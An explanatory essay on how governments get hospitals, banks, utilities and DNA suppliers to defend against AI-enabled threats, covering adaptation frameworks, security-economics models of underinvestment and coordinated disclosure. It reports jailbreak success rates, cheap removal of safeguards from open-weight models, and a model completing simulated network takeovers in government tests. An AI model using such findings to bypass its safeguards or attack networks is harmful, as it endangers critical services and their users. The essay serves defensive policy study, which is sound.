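# How governments coordinate defences against AI-enabled threats that organisations outside the AI companies must carry out

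## Which defences fall to organisations outside the AI companies

Artificial intelligence (AI) makes some old kinds of harm easier to cause. People already use it to look for ways into computer systems and to imitate a relative or boss who urgently needs money, and many researchers worry that it will help someone make a dangerous pathogen. A company or government can change or restrict the AI model, the trained program that writes the code or imitates the voice, or somebody can protect whatever the model's user wants to attack. Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, control the model but not a hospital's network, a bank's payment checks or the order desk of a firm that makes DNA.

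Downstream defenders are organisations other than frontier AI companies that must act to prevent or limit harm from AI-enabled threats. This large group includes water utilities, telephone networks, town councils and the volunteers who maintain free software, many of whom never chose to be involved with AI. Governments can do only a little of the defensive work themselves. They mostly try to get others to do it by warning them, paying them, ordering them or making them liable when things go wrong.

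### A flaw at a water company

A water company's engineers might check the pumps from home through a remote-access program. If a mistake in that program lets anyone who enters a very long user name get past the password check, the mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. The user name that lets an attacker in, or a small program that sends it, is an exploit. Once the firm that wrote the remote-access program learns of the mistake, it can write a patch, a software change that removes the vulnerability, and post it online.

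The remote-access program gives access to the controllers that switch the pumps on and off. Engineers call such controllers operational technology, meaning computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and power switches. The water supply counts as critical infrastructure, like power, health care, payments and communications, because its failure would seriously harm the public.

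A software patch protects a water company only after the company installs it. Its staff first have to notice the patch, check that the new version still works with a fifteen-year-old pump controller, and find an hour when pumping can stop. Meanwhile, an attacker can study the patch to work out what it repairs, then attack any company that has not yet installed it. The AI developer can't install the patch for these companies, and usually neither can the firm that wrote it.

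### Adaptation, and how it differs from restricting the model

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call this side of the problem adaptation, which they define as reducing the harm society should expect from advanced AI while holding fixed which capabilities exist and how widely they have spread. They compare it to climate policy, where preparing for the warming that happens anyway is a separate job from cutting emissions.

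Bernardi and colleagues describe a chain of five events. A developer creates a capability; the capability spreads to users; someone uses it in a way that could cause harm; the use succeeds, which they call the initial harm; and the initial harm leads to wider damage. Training a model to refuse certain requests acts on the first event, and releasing it only to selected customers acts on the second. They call both of these capability-modifying interventions. Adaptation covers every intervention that acts on a later event. Its three forms are easiest to see in a single case, such as a criminal using a model to write spear-phishing emails (messages tailored to particular people) to employees of an arms manufacturer to get secret documents.

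Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. The manufacturer can keep its staff's names and contact details off the internet, so that the criminal can't use them to tailor an attack. A credible threat of punishment also counts as avoidance because it is meant to deter people before they commit a crime, even though courts impose sentences afterwards.

A company defending itself against phishing assumes that criminals will still send the emails, and tries to make them fail. It trains its staff, installs software that flags suspicious messages, and lets only a few people open the most sensitive files, requiring a colleague's approval each time.

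Remedy takes effect after the criminal gets in. For example, the company might have planted false documents among the real ones, making the stolen set worth less to a buyer.

The same scheme applies to an attack on critical infrastructure. Avoidance includes better detection of intruders. Defence includes networks through which organisations share warnings, and AI that finds and repairs flaws. Remedy includes backup power for hospitals, compensation for victims, and practice at restarting an electricity grid. Bernardi and colleagues offer these examples as an aid to brainstorming and make no claim about which work best, so a government can't use the framework alone to decide which to fund.

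The boundary between the two kinds of measure is also less clear than the definition suggests. Staged release, in which a developer gives a model to a few users before everyone else, is a restriction on the model, but Bernardi and colleagues recommend it chiefly because it gives the rest of society time to adapt.

They also use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to keep spotting risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking whether they worked. They expect trouble with carrying out the responses. The people who need to act may not know it, the institutions that could get them to act together may be weak or missing, and some measures need several countries to cooperate. With smoking, for example, decades passed between the discovery that it kills and serious measures against it.

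### Why developers' safeguards leave work for others

A developer can train its model to refuse harmful requests, filter the model's inputs and outputs, and close the accounts of customers who break its rules. These safeguards stop some people but often fail against skilled attackers. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, estimated that sophisticated attackers succeeded around half the time when they had ten attempts, even though models had become better at resisting some attacks during the year.

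Better training may lower that number, but it helps less with a problem that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, describe in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model cannot see. A phishing campaign consists of reading public profiles, picking targets, writing friendly emails and logging in with the passwords that come back. A request for a persuasive email to an accountant looks the same whether it comes from a marketing department or a thief. The harmful part is the plan, which sits in the attacker's own code. This argument is weaker for a request to write a working exploit for a particular program, because its purpose is easier to guess. But defenders also write exploits, to check that a suspected flaw is real, so a flat refusal hurts them too.

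Developers also cannot control how people run open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download. Bernardi and colleagues cite experiments in which small teams cheaply removed the safeguards from such models. Some developers release models without safeguards, as the French company Mistral has done so that users can build their own. Parameters can also leak, as those of Meta's Llama did a week after Meta offered the model to researchers on request. The *International AI Safety Report* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones in late 2025. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the 2026 edition adds that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and to trace.

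The number of developers also grows, because training a model to any given level of ability keeps getting cheaper. The computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Bernardi and colleagues cite a count that, by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 did. A rule covering every model above a fixed level of ability would therefore have to apply to more and smaller developers each year, and eventually to individuals.

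Even if every AI model refused every harmful request, the flaw in the water company's remote-access program would still let strangers in. People found and used such flaws long before language models existed, and only the water company can close this one on its own machines.

### Who has to act, and who can make them

Some defences spread without help from government. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) distinguished these from defences that require coordination. A single, well-organised actor, such as a research laboratory or a technology start-up, will adopt a defence as soon as it works and is worth the money. Governments and big corporations, which have the most to lose, can then use it as well. Brundage and colleagues inferred that the worst attacks, such as one on a weapons facility, were also the least likely.

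Most potential victims are small businesses, poor states, private individuals, and companies that are slow to take up new technology, and they rarely look for defences themselves. Defences have to be built into products they already use, which may take coordinated regulation, or be offered to them at a very low price. Large technology companies do this with spam filters, though this ties people more closely to those companies. Non-profit organisations do it too, such as Mozilla with its Firefox browser. How general a defence is also matters, because if every new attack needs a tailored defence, somebody has to keep paying for new ones.

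Brundage and colleagues also raised the problem of incentives. People whose data leaks in a breach are seldom the ones who could have prevented it. In all three of the threats that worry governments most, those who must act are likewise not those who benefit. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, suggest measuring a country's readiness for cyber and biological threats by indicators such as how many organisations install patches, how far they meet the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive, and whether anyone screens purchases of synthetic DNA. Patching, compliance and screening are each the responsibility of identifiable organisations.

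| Threat | Defensive measure | Who must carry it out | Who benefits | Which public authority can require it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Write and publish a patch | The software's maker or volunteer maintainers | Everyone who runs the software | In the EU, market-surveillance authorities under the Cyber Resilience Act, for commercial products once its main duties apply; for unpaid volunteers, usually nobody |
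| Cyberattack | Install the patch; keep operational technology away from the open internet | Utilities, hospitals, public bodies | Their customers and patients, and organisations connected to them | Sector regulators; in the EU, national authorities under NIS2 |
| Fraud by impersonation | Delay or stop a suspicious payment | Banks and payment firms | Customers who would have lost money | Financial supervisors and payments regulators |
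| Fraud by impersonation | Block calls that display a false number | Telephone companies | The people called, and their banks | Telecoms regulators |
| Biological misuse | Check DNA orders for dangerous sequences, and check the buyer | DNA suppliers | The general public, in every country | Research funders, through conditions on grants; a duty on every supplier takes legislation |
| Biological misuse | Detect outbreaks early and hold medical stocks | Public health agencies and hospitals | The general public | Health ministries, and legislatures through their budgets |

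Powers differ between countries, so the last column gives typical cases. It is also the most uneven column. Supervisors can already inspect and fine banks, for example, but no one oversees a volunteer who maintains a free software package, even though thousands of companies may depend on it.

### What changed in April 2026

For years, much of this argument was about models that did not exist yet. *Project Glasswing* (2026), published by the US company Anthropic on 7 April, introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model. The company had used it to find thousands of vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and allowed an attacker to crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another, 16 years old, was in FFmpeg,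 which many programs use to handle video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it.

Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. By June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and about 150 further organisations were joining. Someone must write a patch for each flaw, and everyone who runs the software must then install it.

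These are a company's statements about its own product, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the model separately. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* includes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from initial reconnaissance to complete control, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, which centres on operational technology, though it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of that network.

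In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the operational-technology simulation in 3 of 10.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, reports that the May result came from the version Anthropic's partners had received on 7 April, while AISI's first test used an earlier internal version. The rise from three to six therefore does not represent a month of progress. With only ten attempts in each test, chance could also explain a good part of the gap.

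In AISI's tests, the simulated networks were small and had no active defenders. The model started with access to them and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The results do indicate that it could take over a small, badly defended network, and many real organisations run networks like that. AISI therefore advised organisations to install security updates regularly, control access, configure their systems securely and keep thorough logs.

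Some sceptics thought the whole affair overblown, and they have decent evidence when it comes to finding flaws, which is a different skill from writing exploits for them. Epoch AI combined the results of about fifteen tests and estimated that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend in writing exploits, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Its lead in finding flaws is less clear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded across 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but the search had a lot of new funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a piece of free software that had already been heavily audited and checked with other AI tools. Older models may well have been able to find many of the flaws recorded elsewhere.

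Which model deserves the credit matters less to downstream defenders than it might seem, because more flaws are coming to light either way and exploits are getting easier to write. Epoch AI concludes that if such capabilities became widely available, organisations would have to patch much faster to avoid a big rise in successful attacks.

### How much weight downstream defences can bear

Official bodies now treat defences outside the AI companies as a separate subject. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an international list of research priorities, has a chapter on societal resilience alongside chapters on risk assessment, building trustworthy systems and control. The current disagreement is about how much emphasis these defences should get.

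Narayanan and Kapoor favour relying mainly on defences downstream of the model, though they think safeguards in the model put off casual attackers. They point out that the best protection against phishing came from spam filters, browser warnings, secure operating systems and staff training, not from controlling who can write an email. Decades of attacks by humans had forced people to improve those defences. Narayanan and Kapoor reject what they call nonproliferation, or attempts to limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. If that is the only defence, a leak or a cheaper training method leaves no protection. Restrictions can also keep good tools from people trying to find flaws in their own systems.

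One reply is that some capabilities will spread faster than society can adapt. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes that advanced AI will be slow to spread once it exists. A month after the Mythos announcement, the journalist Derek Thompson asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI is a normal technology at all. As Kapoor and Narayanan summarise him, he argues that models can develop dangerous new abilities that their developers did not expect, and that this justifies extraordinary measures, including bans on releasing some products.

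The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* responds that its case rests on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given tool, and never rested on AI spreading slowly. Fuzzers, programs that bombard software with odd inputs until something breaks, have for years found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download them, and defenders ended up making better use of them. The paper admits that past transitions hurt. In the early years of the internet, teenagers brought down leading shopping sites and search engines.

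The fuzzer comparison seems only half right. A fuzzer finds a crash, but a skilled person must still turn it into an attack, and turning flaws into attacks is where Epoch AI sees the clearest jump. Kapoor and Narayanan grant in their essay that attackers do not have to go through slow organisational adoption. The budgets, old equipment and procurement rules that slow the useful spread of AI in organisations such as hospitals also slow the spread of defences, but they do not slow criminals. Kapoor and Narayanan also name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as being at real risk.

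Still, their point about time is hard to dismiss. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, then restricting the best ones delays wider access to similar capabilities by months. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release can help defenders prepare, but the delay is useful only if people downstream use it to do so.

Focusing on defences outside the AI companies can also seem unfair. If a company sells a tool that makes cyberattacks cheaper and hospitals have to pay for better security, this approach seems to let the company off. Kapoor and Narayanan see the appeal of this objection, and call restrictions on AI companies "morally satisfying" because the burden falls on those who create the risk. They reply that such restrictions limit toolmakers because of what criminals do and block everyone else's legitimate uses.

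Who must do the work is a separate question from who should pay for it. Only a hospital can patch its own systems, but it does not follow that it should bear the whole cost. Anthropic's credits and donations show that a developer can pay for part of the work, though $4 million is a small sum to divide among the world's open-source maintainers.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge a more practical weakness in the downstream view. A government can restrict a model by ordering a handful of companies to act, but to make a country resilient it has to pass laws, find money, get its agencies to cooperate, build early-warning systems and reach a very large number of organisations. Kapoor and Narayanan do not think the US federal government is very good at this.

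## Why spreading responsibility leads to too little protection

A hospital that installs a patch pays for all the work but keeps only part of the benefit, because the laboratories, clinics and suppliers whose computers connect to its own also become safer. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit of one organisation's decision that falls on others. An organisation that counts only its own gains and losses tends to buy less protection than would be best for everyone it affects.

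*The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) argues that bad incentives cause security failures at least as often as bad design does. It gives the example of viruses from about 2000, which typically made the computers they infected attack the website of a company such as Microsoft. People might well have paid $20 to stop a virus from wiping their own hard disks, but they had little reason to pay it to protect Microsoft.

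The losses are larger when a company holds other people's data. In 2017 intruders stole the credit reports of 143 million people from the US credit bureau Equifax. As Moore (2024) points out in *Security Economics Knowledge Guide*, much of the harm fell outside the company. Banks and health-care organisations may have suffered more fraud, and the US government had to worry about employees with security clearances whose finances had been exposed.

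Moore uses the same reasoning to explain why so much operational technology is reachable from the internet, despite advice against it. A remote connection saves an operator money every day, and few attacks on such equipment have become public. If an attack does cut off the water supply, customers bear much of the cost. Moore concludes that connecting the equipment is rational for many operators.

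### Three ways in which efforts combine

How far protection falls short depends on how organisations' efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three cases in 1983, and *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) applied them to computer systems. In the table, x₁ to xₙ are the efforts of n organisations and X is the protection they all receive. To free-ride is to benefit from protection that others provide.

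| How efforts combine | Formula | Who free-rides | A defence close to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of efforts | X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | Everyone except the organisation that gains most for each unit of cost | Testing a large program for its many flaws |
| Weakest link | X = min(x₁, …, xₙ) | Nobody, but the least motivated organisation sets the level for all | Keeping intruders out of a shared network |
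| Best shot | X = max(x₁, …, xₙ) | Everyone except the one organisation that does the work | Finding one particular flaw in shared software |

In Varian's model, organisation i values a working system at vᵢ and pays cᵢ for each unit of effort. The system works with probability P(X), which rises with X but more and more slowly. The organisation chooses its effort xᵢ to maximise vᵢP(X) − cᵢxᵢ, so it stops when another unit would cost more than it adds in expected value.

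Suppose that a bank and a clinic share a system. A working system is worth 10 to the bank and 4 to the clinic, and each unit of effort costs either of them 1. The probability that the system works is P(X) = 1 − e^(−X), where X is the effort put into it. Acting alone, the bank would work until the system was 90% reliable, and the clinic would stop at 75%.

If the system's reliability depends on the combined effort of the bank and the clinic, the clinic does nothing, because the bank's work already makes the system more reliable than the clinic would make it alone. The system ends up 90% reliable, although 93% would be best for the two together. The gap grows as more organisations use the system. Varian shows that if the organisations are all alike, their total effort stays the same as their number grows, while the effort that would be best for the group keeps rising.

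When everyone's protection depends on the weakest link, the bank gains nothing by working harder than the clinic, so it also stops at 75%, although 86% would be best for the two together. They could also settle at any lower level, including no effort at all, because neither can improve protection by acting alone. Neither benefits from free-riding, because an organisation that cuts its own effort also cuts its own protection. But new members make things worse if their costs differ, because everyone's safety then depends on the member that finds protection most expensive.

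In the best-shot case, Varian expects the bank to do the work because it has the most to gain. With these numbers, the clinic could do it instead. If the clinic has already reached 75%, the bank would have to start from nothing and spend 2.3 to reach 90%, and the improvement would be worth only 1.5 to it. Each might therefore wait to see whether the other goes first.

Finding a particular flaw is close to a best-shot problem, because a second discovery of the same flaw adds almost nothing. Thousands of organisations could have paid someone to look for the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, but a single AI company found it. A researcher who reports a flaw may earn a reputation or a reward from the software's maker but, as Moore notes, never close to what the discovery is worth to all the users. Anderson and Moore class software testing as a sum-of-efforts problem, which is also right if a program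 has many flaws and different testers find different ones. Writing the program is closer to a weakest-link problem, because one careless programmer can let an attacker in. They infer that software companies should hire more testers, and fewer but better programmers.

A shared network is close to the weakest-link case because an intruder who controls one machine can often reach the others. Few real defences fit any of the three cases exactly. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985), which corrects his earlier article, gives a formula for the cases between the sum and the weakest link. The formula ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight. The result is the plain sum if every weight is one, and the weakest link if only the smallest contribution counts. A network with good internal barriers would fall between the two.

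People free-ride less than textbook theory predicts, and how much they do so depends on how individual contributions combine. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed in experiments that, as expected, people free-ride least when the smallest contribution determines the outcome (weakest link) and most when the largest does (best shot).

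### When protection pays only if others protect themselves

In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. The bomb was in a bag that had been checked in at Malta and changed planes at Frankfurt and London without being inspected at either airport. An airline could search all its own passengers' luggage and still lose a plane to a bag transferred from another airline. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) starts from this problem and extends it to computer networks. The title refers to situations in which one organisation's risk depends on whether others protect themselves.

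Take two identical firms with connected networks. Each can buy protection at cost c, and a breach would cost it L. An unprotected firm suffers a direct breach with probability p, which protection reduces to zero. An unprotected partner also passes on a breach with probability q, and protection can't stop that, because the firm's systems trust whatever comes from the partner. A second breach adds nothing to the loss. Each firm can then expect these costs:

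| | Partner protected | Partner unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Firm protects itself | c | c + qL |
| Firm does not | pL | pL + (1 − p)qL |

The factor (1 − p) appears because a breach from the partner matters only if the firm has not already suffered a direct one.

A firm can pay c to remove a probability p of being breached directly, and a breach would cost it L. If its partner is protected, the firm protects itself if c < pL. If the partner is unprotected, a breach can also arrive through the partner with probability q. The firm then protects itself only if c + qL < pL + (1 − p)qL, which simplifies to c < p(1 − q)L. This threshold is lower because the firm's own protection doesn't prevent the loss when a breach arrives through the partner.

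Suppose L = 100, p = 0.2, q = 0.5 and c = 15. The thresholds are then 20 and 10, and the cost of protection lies between them. A firm with a protected partner will protect itself, because it pays 15 to avoid an expected loss of 20. A firm with an unprotected partner will not, because its expected cost is 15 + 50 = 65 with protection and 20 + 0.8 × 50 = 60 without it. Two outcomes are therefore stable. Either both firms protect themselves at a cost of 15 each, or neither does and each can expect to lose 60. Firms that start unprotected stay that way, although each would be 45 better off if both protected themselves.

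If protection cost 30, the problem would be free-riding. Both firms would still be better off if both protected themselves, at 30 each instead of 60. But a firm whose partner was protected would save 10 by dropping its own protection, so reassurance about the partner would not be enough. Governments need to know which problem they face, because temporary pressure can permanently solve a lack of reassurance, while free-riding returns as soon as the pressure stops.

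The bad outcome is harder to escape when more firms share the network. If a firm has k unprotected partners, each of which may independently pass on a breach, its threshold is p(1 − q)ᵏL, which shrinks towards zero as k grows. Suppose 21 firms share a network and q is 0.05 for each connection. With p, L and c as before, a firm protects itself as long as no more than five of the others are unprotected. If a government persuades 15 firms to protect themselves, each of the remaining six has only five unprotected partners and will do the same without further help. This effect is called tipping. When firms differ, it matters which ones act first. Brookings' *Interdependent security implications for homeland security policy and other areas* explains that one company in a strategic position, or a small group, may lead all the others to protect themselves. Heal and Kunreuther, in *Interdependent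 Security: A General Model*, prove that the smallest group able to do this is also the cheapest one to persuade.

A connected firm gains more from protecting itself when other firms do the same, whereas a person gains less from vaccination as more of their neighbours are vaccinated, and some people will always hold out. Anderson and Moore summarise Kunreuther and Heal's result as showing that one person's protection may discourage others from investing, which is true of vaccination but not of connected firms.

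### What AI does to the thresholds

AI can make it easier to break into a firm and to move from that firm into the next, so it may raise both p and q. If p doubles to 0.4 and q stays at 0.5, the lower threshold rises from 10 to 20. Protection that costs 15 is then worth buying whatever the partner does, and the bad outcome is no longer stable. If q also rises, to 0.9, the lower threshold falls to 4, so a firm has less incentive to act alone than before AI raised the risks, even though the danger is greater. Two unprotected firms can each expect to lose 94, while a firm that protects itself alone faces an expected cost of 105.

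Kunreuther and Heal assume that q cannot exceed p on a computer network, because a machine has to be infected before it can infect others. A q of 0.5 with a p of 0.2 therefore makes sense only if intruders often use the partner as a route without doing it much harm. Even if q never exceeds p, more dangerous attackers can first strengthen and then weaken each firm's reason to protect itself. If every breach spreads, for example, q = p and the lower threshold is p(1 − p)L, which is 16 when p is 0.2, 24 when it is 0.4 and 9 when it is 0.9.

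### How well the assumptions hold

In Kunreuther and Heal's model, firms are identical, know all the costs and probabilities, and choose once between complete protection and none. They care only about average losses, so they would not pay extra to avoid a ruinous one. Stable underinvestment is also possible under weaker assumptions. An appendix published by the US National Academies lists three conditions that are enough: several breaches do no more harm than one, each party's risk depends on what others do, and nobody knows for certain whether a loss will occur.

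Fixed values of p and q are harder to accept, because attackers choose their targets. *Interdependent Defense Games* (2012) therefore extends the model to deliberate attacks. Kunreuther and Heal give the example of a burglar alarm with a sign outside, which sends the burglar to the house next door. A firm's visible protection may likewise push attacks onto other firms. Hidden protection has the opposite effect. Thieves can't tell which cars contain Lojack, a tracking device, so every car owner in the area benefits. According to research that Kunreuther and Heal cite, the benefit to society of one more device in a high-crime area was up to 15 times its cost, and the buyer received less than a tenth of that benefit. This is unusually good evidence of an externality, but it comes from car theft rather than AI-enabled attacks.

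Varian also considers an attacker who weighs costs against gains. If the defender has the lower ratio of cost to gain, the attacker gives up, and the defender needs only enough effort to deter further attacks. If the attacker has the lower ratio, the defender has to make the greatest effort it can, and the attacks continue anyway. AI that makes attacks cheaper could therefore move a firm from the first situation to the second, unless it makes defence cheaper by at least as much.

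Few firms could work out their thresholds. Companies prefer to hide attacks, so others cannot easily estimate how likely one is or what it would cost. Buyers also struggle to judge how secure the software they depend on is. Anderson and Moore compare them to people shopping for a used car in a town with 50 good ones worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000. Buyers who can't tell the good cars from the bad won't pay extra for quality, so owners of good cars withdraw them and the price falls to about $1,000. Similarly, software makers have little reason to spend money on security that customers can't see.

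Moore says security chiefs mostly follow published lists of good practice instead of calculating how much to spend. Under the well-known Gordon-Loeb rule, a firm should never spend more than 37% of its expected loss on security. But Gordon and Loeb chose the underlying mathematics for convenience, and Moore warns against using the rule to set a budget.

Surveys suggest that many firms spend too little, though not always for the reasons in the model. The trade site My TechDecisions reported on a study of security chiefs, mostly at large firms, in which 46% thought their own organisation spent the right amount and 64% thought their peers spent too little. Most attributed the growing support for their work to news of big breaches elsewhere. For *Managerial Insights on Investment Strategy in Cybersecurity* (2025), Tedeschi, Marzi and colleagues surveyed 1,083 managers in Europe, the UK and the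 United States, who named limited resources, a shortage of skilled staff and resistance within the firm as obstacles. Large and high-tech firms were more active, while small ones varied widely. *Empirical Evidence on the Determinants of Cybersecurity Investments in Private Sector Firms* reports that firms invest more when they treat security as part of their financial controls.

None of these surveys tests whether a firm cuts its spending because its partners are unprotected. But they suggest that a small hospital with nobody to install patches may fail to act even when protection would clearly be worth the money.

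It is also hard to show how much protection achieves. Firms that spend more on security often suffer more attacks, because valuable targets spend more and because many firms start spending after a breach. Moore cites one study that accounted for industry and the timing of the spending and found that firms with more safeguards had fewer incidents. How much money those safeguards save is still largely unknown.

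### Remedies and their drawbacks

A subsidy lowers the cost of protection. In the example where protection costs 15, protecting alone saves a firm 10, so a grant of slightly more than 5 is enough to make it worthwhile. The government has to pay only one of the two firms, because the other gains from protecting itself once its partner is protected. As Kunreuther and Heal point out, a fine of the same size on unprotected firms has the same effect, and nobody pays it if it works. If protection costs 30, both firms need support for as long as the threat lasts. The main objection to subsidies is that the government must know figures that even the firms don't know. Firms will stay unprotected if the grant is too small, and if every firm receives one, much of the money goes to those that would have acted anyway. *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game* (2013) mentions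 another option, rewarding those who have not suffered a breach, but this would give firms one more reason to hide breaches.

A minimum standard requires less calculation. If the law obliges both firms to protect themselves, each pays 15 instead of losing 60, so each has reason to welcome the rule as long as it also binds the other. A minimum standard especially suits weakest-link defences because it raises the lowest level of effort. But regulators can't measure security the way they measure pollution. Moore observes that they check whether a firm follows certain procedures and hope that these make it safer. A firm may then do only what inspectors check, and the procedures can become outdated as attackers' tools improve.

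Liability makes a firm pay for the harm it passes on. By Kunreuther and Heal's calculation, the firm would then protect itself whenever c < (p + q)L, which in the example means at any cost below 70. Courts don't need to know the right safeguards in advance, because the firm that would have to pay looks for them itself. Economists usually want liability to fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, which for a software flaw is often the software's maker. Varian shows that this is not enough when security depends on whichever party makes the least effort, because a party that will be compensated in full has no reason to make any. He recommends a negligence rule, under which only a party that took less than a set level of care has to pay.

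Liability is hard to apply in practice because fault is hard to prove. After the Lockerbie bombing, investigators needed months of forensic work to establish which bag had held the bomb and where it had come from. An intruder who has passed through several companies' networks can be just as hard to trace.

An insurer can reward protection with a lower premium, but the discount is too small if each firm has its own insurer. The first firm's insurer knows that a breach may still come from the unprotected partner, so it can offer at most 10, and protection costs 15. A single insurer covering both firms could require both to protect themselves and take 20 off each premium. Insurers also find it hard to see what their customers do, and Moore reports that they rely on questionnaires that customers do not always answer accurately. A bigger obstacle is that one flaw in a popular program can hit thousands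 of policyholders at once, whereas fires in different towns rarely happen on the same day. Anderson and Moore give such simultaneous losses as a reason why insurers find some cyber-risks unattractive.

Firms can also promise to protect themselves if others do. When protection costs 15, such a promise is easy to keep, because each firm wants to protect itself once its partner has. An industry association can collect the promises and have its members refuse to connect with anyone who stays out, as Kunreuther and Heal imagine airlines refusing bags from carriers that don't screen them. Varian finds that when organisations act in turn and can see what others have done, a weakest-link system settles at the best of its stable levels. But where protection depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, this visibility can lower the total, because whoever moves first may do nothing and leave the work to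 the next.

A promise is worth little if nobody can check whether it is kept. Moore cites research on a seal meant to show that a website was trustworthy, which found that bad sites were more than twice as likely as good ones to carry it. If protection costs 30, every firm also has a reason to break its promise once the others have kept theirs.

Central provision, in which a public body does the work for everyone, suits best-shot defences. Suppose finding a flaw costs 50 and is worth 1 to each of 1,000 organisations. None will pay for the search alone, though together they would gain 1,000. A government can pay for it once and give everybody the result. For weakest-link defences, it would have to do the work inside each organisation, and few governments have the staff for that. Organisations may also do less for themselves once the state does more. Kunreuther and Heal cite a study of fire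 departments by the economists Peter Orszag and Joseph Stiglitz, who noted that individuals tend to spend less on safety when governments spend more.

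## Warning defenders and giving them early access to AI models

When a new AI model is good at breaking into computers, its developer's testers are usually the first to know. The engineers at a water company may find out months later, from the news or from a break-in. AI companies and governments can shorten that wait. They can warn defenders that attacks are about to get easier, which is enough for a hospital to speed up its patching or take old equipment off the internet. They can share the details of particular flaws, which mainly helps whoever can write the patch. Or they can give defenders access to the model so that defenders can look for flaws themselves.

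### Reporting a dangerous capability

Under the established practice of coordinated vulnerability disclosure, software researchers report a flaw privately to those who can fix it, then publish it once a fix is ready or a deadline has passed. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) proposed a similar practice for AI capabilities that seriously threaten security or public safety. They call these capabilities dual-use because defenders can often use them too. They revised the proposal repeatedly while interviewing 66 experts from government, industry, universities and think tanks.

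Under one proposal, whoever discovers a dangerous AI capability reports it to a coordinator, preferably a government office set up by Congress. The coordinator judges how serious the report is and passes it to those who can respond. One agency takes the lead for each kind of risk. For cyberattacks, it would be the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks in the United States.

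O'Brien and colleagues give a fictional example. Partway through training a model, a developer notices that the model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure by itself. The developer tells the coordinator, who tells CISA. CISA checks the result and alerts the National Security Council, while the developer guards the model more closely. Federal agencies and the developer then use the model to find flaws in several sectors. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model, uses it against American infrastructure and achieves almost nothing.

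The good outcome in this example depends on having a whole year and on operators installing the patches, which the example assumes. O'Brien and colleagues say early warning helps only if attackers don't know that the capability exists or can't get a model that has it. Anthropic gave up on the first condition when it publicly announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. But secrecy would have had a drawback too, because a private warning reaches only the organisations on the distribution list, which could easily leave out small utilities.

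A vulnerability stops mattering once everyone has installed a patch, but a model that is good at finding vulnerabilities will keep finding new ones. Defenders therefore need a steady supply of information rather than a single notice.

O'Brien and colleagues found several reasons why people might not report. Companies feared that the government would leak their trade secrets, and that sharing test results with competitors would break antitrust law. A researcher who got a model to work out nuclear secrets might commit a crime by producing the evidence. If nobody defines which capabilities count, companies may instead report everything to be safe and overwhelm the coordinator.

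A case from July 2026 went much as the proposal intends. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Mythos Preview to find a serious weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and a better attack on a simplified version of AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's data. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*, Anthropic told the US government and industry partners in advance and coordinated the disclosure of the HAWK weakness with HAWK's designers.

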